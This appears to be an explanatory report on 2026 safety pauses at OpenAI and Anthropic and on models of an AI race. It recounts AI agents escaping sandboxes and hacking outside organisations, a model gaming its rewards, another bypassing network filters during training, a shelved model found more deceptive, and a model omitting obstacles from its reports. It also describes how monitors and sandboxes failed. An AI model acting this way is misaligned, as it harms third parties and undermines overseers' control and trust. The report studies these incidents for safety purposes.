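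On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests run by an outside evaluator, whose test environment had internet access by mistake. Staff found the cases by reviewing about 141,000 past test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. On 4 August AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

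On 14 August, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic also maintained that it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. OpenAI disclosed a pause on 18 August, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* described the two companies as publicly diverging.

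The difference was smaller than it looked. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents. It had also paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers, and briefly paused its own. Most of the training had resumed by then, but some of the riskier tasks were still on hold.

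Anthropic told Axios, for *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), that the pause was meant to give it time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. It gave no start date, but if "several weeks" means at least three, the pause had begun by about 10 August, four days before the risk report came out. Anthropic was therefore probably holding back part of its training when it told the public that no pause was required. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because the report was about whether growing ability required a halt to the company's most capable models, while the pause covered particular training tasks. But someone who read only the August report would have underestimated how much the incidents were disrupting Anthropic's training.

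The report also relied on Anthropic's ability to notice when something went wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, questioned that ability because the company had missed the three break-ins until OpenAI's troubles led it to look. Anthropic later acknowledged the gap. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of test records afterwards.

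Anthropic had put considerable effort into safety earlier in the year, before any of these incidents became public. In February it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards, for example by writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. By spring it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and in April it froze changes to them for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use and fixed those tasks before using them again.

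In the same month Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Axios presented this as part of the response to the incidents, but Anthropic dates it to April. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back to its old work, and most had met them by early summer. The effort did not cover tests run by other organisations, where the three break-ins happened. Both companies had put more protection around training and internal use than around hacking tests, in which they ran models with reduced safeguards and set them problems that rewarded persistence.

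An experiment suggests that checking training tasks was worthwhile. Anthropic trained a copy of a large model on 80 tasks it had found were open to cheating. In simulations of the summer's incidents, this copy tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's released models, misbehaved less. Another AI model simulated the computer systems' responses, so it is uncertain how closely the behaviour would match a real incident. The real checking was also imperfect, since human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms, much as OpenAI's staff had let a test continue in June.

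### A second breach and a shelved model

On 20 September, soon after OpenAI introduced its new controls, a model in training got stuck on a task to identify the author of a blog post. It was supposed to have no live internet access, but it found a gap in the company's network filtering and questioned a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, the written argument for safety, had assumed that the model could not reach the internet. Like the sandbox validation in July, the safety case depended on a barrier that a capable model could get around.

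Monitoring detected the activity within 15 minutes, according to Infobae's *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026), whereas in July the agents in Hugging Face's systems had gone undetected for about a week. The response was still slow. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, staff were unsure whether it should have been stopped, and someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

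OpenAI then suspended the training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. It abandoned the model that had reached the chatbot. During the pause, it set its own models to attack its defences. These models escaped from their virtual machines and found routes to the internet through internal services that OpenAI had left running after July. OpenAI would probably have found fewer of these flaws if it had kept training and fixed only the flaw that the abandoned model had used.

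Since then, OpenAI has trained its frontier models on a stored copy of web pages, with no live internet access. It has also built a central control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

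This is the strongest evidence that a failed test can lead a developer to give up something substantial. OpenAI gave up a finished or nearly finished product because of how it behaved in tests, although nobody had reported that the model had harmed anyone. The earlier incidents also contributed to the decision, because OpenAI had tightened its alignment requirements in response to the July breach. A model with the same scores might have met the requirements a few months earlier.

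OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, it was more likely to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Before the release, OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduced these omissions but did not eliminate them.

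OpenAI seems to have been willing to release a model that behaved roughly as well as the previous one. This is a reasonable minimum, but it is less reassuring when the new model also showed more signs of recognising tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". The requirements include safety cases and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it goes to customers.

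### Models that stay inside the company

Deciding not to release a model would not have prevented the July breach, since OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of it. Companies use some unreleased models heavily. In its August risk report, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that it had no plans to release. Staff were using it a great deal for coding, agentic work and generating data. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz.

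Withholding such a model from customers sacrifices little if it is already speeding up the company's research. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. Mowshowitz suggested other possible reasons for withholding Model 2, such as the model being too specialised to sell, or Anthropic worrying about misuse or about helping other developers catch up. Only some of these reasons concern safety, so the decision is little evidence of what Anthropic would sacrifice for it.

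Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments. Models were already doing so well on its most concrete tests that the tests no longer registered increases in ability. A developer in that position can't get a reassuringly low score, however carefully it runs the tests. It has to rely on behaviour tests, monitoring and the judgement of people who work with the model every day.

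Both companies have since tightened their rules for internal use. OpenAI requires Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them. It also monitors all internal use involving tools. Anthropic extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of frontier agents. In November it introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a newly trained model to help research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

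On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay at an even earlier stage, before there was any model to test. It postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the delay was meant to meet a higher standard of safety and security and that no incident had prompted it. The company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects, and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

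Six weeks is a long delay when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Amodei called such delays costly. The delay is the best counterexample to the view that developers spend on safety only after something goes wrong. It is an imperfect one, because the decision followed months of incidents across the industry, and Anthropic announced it in an essay that also called for new laws to slow AI development. A company arguing for such laws has a reason to show that it is willing to slow down first.

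### David Robinson's resignation

In October David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, including the Astra system card. Mowshowitz reproduces much of Robinson's resignation essay and the replies to it.

Robinson argued that AI companies are not nearly careful enough and that new rules alone would not fix this. The companies would also need a culture like that of a nuclear power station or a busy airport, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that an ordinary human mistake doesn't lead to disaster. He said that, as far as he knew, no colleague he had met at OpenAI had experience in aviation safety or running reactors. He also thought that developers need new science to ensure that more capable models behave well when nobody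 is watching, because researchers do not yet know how to do this and more money and effort alone will not solve the problem.

The summer's events support the first part of his argument. In August, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said it was writing clearer rules about who could stop a run and when staff should raise concerns. In September, staff were still unsure whether to stop the run that had reached the public chatbot. A company can publish a rule in a few days, but staff need to practise it before they will act on it quickly at an awkward moment. OpenAI's 35-second control removes one cause of delay, but someone still has to decide to use it.

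The replies from people who had worked with Robinson were mostly sympathetic. Joshua Achiam, a former head of mission alignment who had recently left OpenAI, called the core of the critique "substantial and correct". He thought practices that were good enough for the models of 2025 were no longer enough. Miles Brundage, another former employee, regretted having helped to popularise "iterative deployment", which means releasing models in stages and learning from how people use them. He thought companies had used the term to justify releasing models with known faults, which taught them nothing new.

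The OpenAI engineer known as roon defended the practice, arguing that if the world has now learned that AI is too dangerous to scale much further, it learned this because companies released models step by step. That is a fair defence of learning from small failures, but it also means that some lessons come after the harm. A month earlier, roon had welcomed the training pauses and hoped that companies would act "proactively" next time, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

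OpenAI's November account of its risk management described several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can limit the harm. This is close to the redundancy Robinson wanted, though he also wanted people trained to work that way. Mowshowitz agreed with Robinson about OpenAI's culture but thought Robinson's proposals would be inadequate for superintelligence, because practices borrowed from airports and power stations depend on engineers understanding the machine.

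### What moved the spending

The table lists the main occasions in 2026 when the two companies are known to have held up their own work for safety reasons.

| When | Company | What prompted the decision | What the company held up | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Signs that a model was gaming its rewards | One training run | 3 days of training discarded |
| April | Anthropic | Faulty training tasks and a growing backlog of checks | Changes to training tasks | About a month |
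| July–August | OpenAI | The Hugging Face breach and early results on Astra | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run |
| July–August | Anthropic | Break-ins at three organisations | Riskier training tasks | Several weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Tests of Astra's hacking ability | Parts of Astra's development and release | 27 days from announcement to release |
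| September | OpenAI | A model reaching the internet during training | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | Alignment tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its release | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | A higher safety standard, with no incident | Pretraining of the next model | At least 6 weeks |

Bad test results cost these developers money. OpenAI gave up a planned release and full access to Astra's most marketable new ability, and Anthropic gave up some training. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that one of its pauses hurt it competitively, and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. Neither company has said how much it lost.

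The incidents led to more lasting changes than the tests did, though they did not always cause longer delays. A test result mostly affected one model, or models of its class. The July breach changed what OpenAI monitors across its research and what it requires of a model's behaviour throughout training, and the September breach ended live internet access in frontier training. GPT-6.1 Astra then had to meet the stricter requirements, and tests determined whether it did.

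Staff pressure may explain part of OpenAI's response. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in August that OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it had not paused. Several senior safety staff had already left. Shlegeris expected this kind of pressure to work on a developer with little will of its own. A public disaster strengthens it because employees no longer have to argue that the danger is real.

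It is harder to tell what companies did after good results. A company that drops a safeguard after a pass has no reason to announce it, so outsiders see the pauses but miss most of the cutbacks. The known cases of companies doing too little came out only because something had gone wrong. OpenAI relied on a sandbox that it had validated, and Anthropic relied on the settings of an outside tester's environment. There may be many similar gaps that did no harm and went unreported, and many cases in which a company quietly kept a safeguard that its own rules no longer required.

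Observers disagree about this record. Mowshowitz, who criticises both companies at length, thought in August that their decisions about what to release and when had so far seemed good, given what they knew at the time. Gizmodo (2026) accused the frontier companies of voicing support for a slowdown while continuing to train and release models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but "ad hoc". The table offers some support for each view, since the companies did stop, but most of the stops lasted weeks.

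The record consists of eight decisions at two companies in less than a year, and most of the details come from the companies themselves. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its findings on the July breach, and METR and Redwood Research published their own study of the models' behaviour. Anthropic agreed to let METR independently investigate its incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents. These investigations deal mainly with how the models behaved, so outsiders can't learn from them what the pauses cost or whether each one was as complete as the company described.

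Employees can fill some of the gap, but doing so can be risky. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October for what it called a breach of trust, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The three dispute the company's account, while OpenAI says the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

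Much less is known about other frontier developers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed in September, only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a test in May.

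## How does a race to superintelligence change the decision?

How much a developer loses by pausing depends on what it thinks it is competing for. A software company that launches a month late loses a month of sales and perhaps some customers. Many people in AI companies and in government think AI developers are competing for something much larger.

### If the winner takes nearly everything

People who expect a race to superintelligence think the first developer to reach it will use it to improve its own AI faster than anyone else can, then turn that advantage into lasting power in business, science or war. They expect a developer that arrives even a few weeks later to get very little. If they are right, each week of delay lowers a developer's chance of winning that power, a loss worth far more than a week's revenue.

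The same argument can make safety work look dangerous. A developer may think that it is more careful than its rivals, or that its own country would use superintelligence better than another would. If so, every week it spends on safeguards raises the chance that a worse developer or country wins. On these premises, even a developer that cares only about a good outcome for the world could decide to spend less on safety.

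In September 2026 President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and repeated that he would not slow the technology down, according to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026). He told a White House audience that the race with China would have a winner and a loser, and that he doubted anyone could come second, according to the Russian news report *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (MK, 2026).

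Dario Amodei's version of the race argument is about which countries win. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". By September he had changed his mind about slowing down, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he proposed pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up. But he still wanted to keep the American lead, and he warned that declining to build AI could leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, had told Congress that America must prevail because AI built in authoritarian countries would carry authoritarianism with it.

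People who promote the idea of an AI race also benefit from it. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and AI firms use the race with China to argue against safety rules, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz's promise to "outrace them in innovation". Their argument may still be correct, but a company that wants fewer rules has a reason to exaggerate the harm a delay would do.

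### The price of a month

In the earlier example, monitoring cost $30 million and removed 80% of the risk of an accident that would cost the company $500 million, so it was worth buying when the chance of danger was above 7.5%. Suppose that setting up the monitoring also delays the release by a month, which the company expects to cost another $40 million. The total cost rises to $70 million, and the break-even chance of danger rises to 70 ÷ (500 × 0.80) = 17.5%. A developer that put the danger at 14% after its model passed the weaker test, and bought the monitoring, would now skip it, although it has learned nothing new about the model.

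The delay also lowers the standard that a test has to meet. Without it, a pass could justify skipping the monitoring only if the test flagged at least about 69% of dangerous models. With it, a test that flags 20% of them is good enough. Larger costs of delay make the test matter less and less:

| Cost of delay | Break-even chance of danger | When the company buys the monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5% | Always, except after a pass on the better test |
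| 40 | 17.5% | With no test, or after a fail |
| 60 | 22.5% | Only after a fail |
| 300 | 82.5% | Never, even after a fail on the better test |

A developer can estimate its cost of delay by multiplying the value of being first by how much waiting lowers its chance of being first. If being first is worth $10 billion and waiting a month lowers the chance by 0.4 percentage points, the month costs $40 million. If being first is worth $1 trillion, the month costs $4 billion. Monitoring in this example is worth at most $400 million, even if an accident is certain, so a developer that believes being first is worth $1 trillion would skip monitoring that delayed it by a month, whatever its tests showed.

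*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the same could happen among governments. If officials find it unacceptable to fall behind a rival, they may come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of the technology.

### Why careful teams cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

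A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Trump's remark that nobody can come second corresponds to an e close to 1.

In the simplest case, no team knows how skilled any team is, itself included. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/µ. It also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the 1/n of cases where it wins, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal, and this happens at

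s = µ/(en), so that the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en)

A large µ means that skill largely decides the race and skimping on safety gains a team little. If µ is at least as large as en (enmity times the number of teams), the teams take no risks. With µ = 1.5 and maximum enmity, the risk of disaster is 25% with two teams and 70% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table shows the risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas with µ = 1.5.

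| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When all the skills are public, the strongest team sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by e, so it cuts safety sharply whenever the second team is close. Adding teams also usually raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case, more teams make it less likely that a weak one wins. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

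The teams in this model know exactly how much risk they are running, and a disaster is as bad for them as for anyone else. Real developers have to infer the risk from tests. A developer that trusts a weak test will overestimate its s and run a greater risk than it chose.

The model simplifies the race considerably by assuming that each team chooses its level of safety once, that teams can't make agreements, and that a careless team does no harm if it loses. The last assumption looks particularly weak, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of a model that the company never planned to release.

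### Where a safety advance goes

Christiano's second response to the safety tax was to reduce it through research, but a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe gives a reason to doubt that this would reduce corner-cutting. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that built an interactive version of the model with Trager, attributes this to risk compensation, the tendency of people to take more risk once an activity becomes safer.

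Suppose a model carries a 10% risk, and researchers find a way to halve it. The developer can keep the same performance and run a 5% risk, or build a more capable model at the old 10%. In a close race, the extra performance may determine who wins. If every developer builds the more capable model, the systems they release are just as risky as before the discovery.

The outcome is different for developers already at the limit of the performance they can afford. They can't use a safety advance to increase performance, so it makes their models safer. Oddly, small advances therefore help most when companies care least about safety. Companies that have been holding back for safety can use the advance to go faster. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be in this group, since both held back training in 2026 that they could otherwise have run.

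In the model, competition usually cancels some or all of the benefit of a safety advance, but total risk rises only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation calls quite restrictive. Large advances still help, because once safety is easy enough to achieve, every developer reaches the limit of its performance. But a passed test could have much the same effect as a small advance. A developer that finds its model safer than it feared can take more risk to increase capability, and a close rival gives it a reason to do so.

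### Racing for a prize that is worth less than nothing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

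They also find that, once there are enough firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In a made-up example, AGI has a 70% chance of going well, which is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, and a 30% chance of ending in a catastrophe in which every firm loses 300. The winner's expected value is 70 − 90 = −20. A firm that stays out while nine others race expects −90, because it would still lose 300 in a catastrophe. If it joins as the tenth, it has a one-in-ten chance of winning, which adds 7, so it expects −83. Each firm is better off joining, although all ten would be better off if nobody raced.

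When asked why firms would still race, Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago answered, "Because other firms are racing." An account of her answer from the university's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) uses it to explain why AI leaders warn about their own technology while spending billions on it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everybody. Their behaviour is consistent with this explanation, but a company might also talk about danger to impress customers or to burden smaller rivals.

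In the example, joining the race left the chance of catastrophe unchanged, but in the full model a firm can affect how fast the others go. If it can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, and every firm can be better off. For the same reason, a publicly funded project has some value if it puts safety before speed. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they also make it safer, because each firm can spend more on both speed and safety.

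### Whether a lead buys safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public skills, a leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution, because cutting safety would gain it too little to justify the risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) found something similar by numerically computing the best strategies for developers who divide their spending between safety and performance. Safety is highest when one developer has an overwhelming advantage, and lower when the competitors are level. It can be lowest when one is only slightly ahead, because the laggards may catch up by trading safety for performance.

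*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* reports that a modest subsidy to a safety-conscious developer can push its rival into taking more risk. The subsidy usually helps if the rival thinks there is almost no danger, since the rival would take those risks anyway.

Amodei defends limits on chip exports to China by arguing that a lead is valuable. He told ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, that if the two countries were "neck and neck" nothing would stop either from pushing on. Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* quotes an estimate by Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra that American developers are six to nine months ahead. He thinks the lead could be about 18 months if Chinese developers did not train their models on the outputs of American ones. Shlegeris expected a lead to do little for safety in practice because advances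 leak to rivals, and by Chhabra's estimate, training on American models' outputs is a large leak.

Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run would use up roughly 15 to 23% of a six-to-nine-month lead over Chinese developers if they kept their pace. That leaves room for one or two such delays. But a lead over China does not ease the competition among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Amodei's plan therefore includes common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries. He says that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.

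### Competing on safety

Amodei had earlier hoped for a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build carefully and still succeed, and companies come to compete on safety. Customers and recruits would favour the careful company, and its rivals would have to copy it. Rivals did copy Anthropic's safety framework, but publishing a policy costs much less than following one.

The mechanism works only for safety that customers can see, and customers may disagree about what makes a product safe. Mills reports that some people consider open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, safer than the leading companies' products, and these models are often cheaper.

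Amodei now wants outside evaluators to work inside each frontier company with employee-like access, and he committed Anthropic to this without waiting for the others. If the evaluators can publish what they find, outsiders could see some of the safety tax that is now hidden, and a company could win business or staff by paying it.

But he no longer thinks competition on safety is enough. In his September essay, he says that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and the second and third steps of his plan depend on other companies and governments. Investors add to the pressure. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on AI over five years. A race to the top seems most likely to raise spending on safety work that buyers and employees can check, and to do little for other safety work.

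### Whether the first to arrive really wins

Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI and education, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* he asks how a small advantage on a frontier model would become military domination. The lead might be in only some abilities and last a few months, and factories, energy, alliances and engineers would still matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh them.

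That last question is a problem for the race argument because the capability that would make winning valuable would also make the system dangerous. A developer loses little by delaying a system for a month if it is only somewhat better than its rivals, since such a system is unlikely to give anyone permanent power. The systems that could give someone permanent power are also the ones their developers are least likely to be able to control.

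Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a state's race to superintelligence defeats the aims that led it to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues against a race, which would make nuclear war more likely and leave safety researchers too little time, while the winner might gain no decisive advantage over the losers. A state that fears its rival will gain such an advantage also has a reason to agree with that rival that neither will try. Verification is the weak point of such an agreement, since a state that distrusts its rival enough to race will also doubt its promises. Beall (2025) told Congress that the race "cannot be won – only survived". He still wanted America to outcompete China commercially and militarily, and would consider a deal on superintelligence only if each side could check the other's compliance.

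### A catastrophe that everyone shares

The trillion-dollar version of the worked example kept the company's loss from an accident at 500. That may be right for a break-in or a data leak, but if the accident is losing control of a superintelligence, the company also loses the prize. If the company has a one-in-four chance of winning, its stake is worth 250,000. After a pass on the better test, with the danger at 5%, monitoring prevents an expected loss of about 0.05 × 0.80 × 250,500 = 10,000. Monitoring and the delay together cost 4,030, so the company should buy it. A very large prize can therefore justify more safety spending or much less, depending on whether the developer expects to lose the prize in an accident.

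Fear of a shared disaster does less to stop the race in David Tan's *The Suicide Region*, which models two states deciding when to deploy a dangerous AI. If a catastrophe would strike both states whichever deployed first, it makes winning and losing worse by the same amount, so only the prize for being first affects the decision. Tan also concludes that smaller disasters will not stop the acceleration, because the prize is still there afterwards. Events in 2026 give him some support. OpenAI and Anthropic soon resumed most of the training they had paused after the break-ins, though with more monitoring.

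Tan's result depends on the danger being about the same whoever goes first. If waiting would give both sides time to make the technology safer, the risk of a shared catastrophe is still a reason to wait. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can keep racing forever only if the risk is low. Slowing down is harder to sustain if they can hide their capabilities from each other.

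So knowing about rivals adds danger in one model, while hiding from them adds danger in another. This is probably because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so seeing a close rival can only tempt them to cut safety. Firms that choose repeatedly can respond to a rival's restraint with restraint of their own, but only if they can see it. A rival would learn about a capability like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 only if Anthropic chose to disclose it.

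It is hard to judge how much governments share this fear. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead states to a stable moratorium on superintelligence, and cites the AI safety institutes and summits of 2023 and 2024 as signs that concern has become mainstream. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI opportunity had since come to drive many political decisions. In September, though, the White House said that the United States and China had agreed on a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to MK. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, had urged the two governments to use their talks that month to discuss losing control of AI and ways to moderate the speed of its development.

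### What people do in a laboratory race

Most of this evidence comes from mathematical models, and people may not behave like the teams in them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of online participants acted as two companies developing a technology. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more whatever the opponent did. The game ended at a random point after at least five rounds, and the company that had gone furthest won a prize. The winner could then lose everything, and the probability of this rose with its share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

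The researchers predicted in advance that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but people did not. A separate measure of how willing people were to take risks did not predict their choices either. Unsafe play was associated with the rival's behaviour. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

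The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but the result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way. The researchers looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as causal. The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, whereas most of the harm from a frontier model would fall on other people.

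The experiment does not test race framing, because every participant was in the same race. To test it, researchers would have to give two groups the same payoffs and the same rival, and tell only one group that the winner takes everything. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, so it is uncertain whether statements like Trump's change how much safety people are willing to give up, or whether a close rival is enough to do that, whatever the contest is called.

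## Have developers kept costly safety commitments when rivals were close?

A developer will be tempted to weaken its safety promises if competition from a close rival makes them seem too burdensome. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their safety frameworks to take rivals' actions into account. Both have since given up time or products for safety, so they have sometimes done more than they promised.

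### OpenAI's adjustment clause

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires in an area of capability if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival did. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

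The reasoning makes sense for misuse. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unguarded model, strict filters on OpenAI's model will stop fewer attacks and still turn away legitimate customers. The reasoning makes much less sense for a model that misbehaves on its own. OpenAI's agents are no less likely to break into another company when a rival is careless, so monitoring them prevents as much harm as before. The clause doesn't distinguish between the two cases, although the condition about overall risk should stop OpenAI from using it in the second case.

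OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival is a weak limit, because OpenAI could keep it with few safeguards if the rival had almost none. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause as soon as OpenAI published it.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models and the protections on them. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce when this has changed a decision.

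OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. If it has, it broke the condition that requires a public acknowledgement. It would also have struggled to meet the first condition, because InfoCom reported that OpenAI said it didn't know whether other developers had comparable standards when it paused training.

The clause still seems to be in force, though perhaps not for long. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates to December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Two weeks after announcing the rewrite, OpenAI placed Astra at that level, and the Astra announcement still linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI therefore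 released its first Critical model under rules it had expected to replace by then, although it added safeguards.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, which is evidence that it will hold a model back when a rival is ahead. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic then had a clear edge among the most capable models. But OpenAI gave up less than it might seem. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the decision as normal business, because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI also hoped to use the same base model for further training, so it lost a release but kept most of its investment.

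### What Anthropic stopped promising

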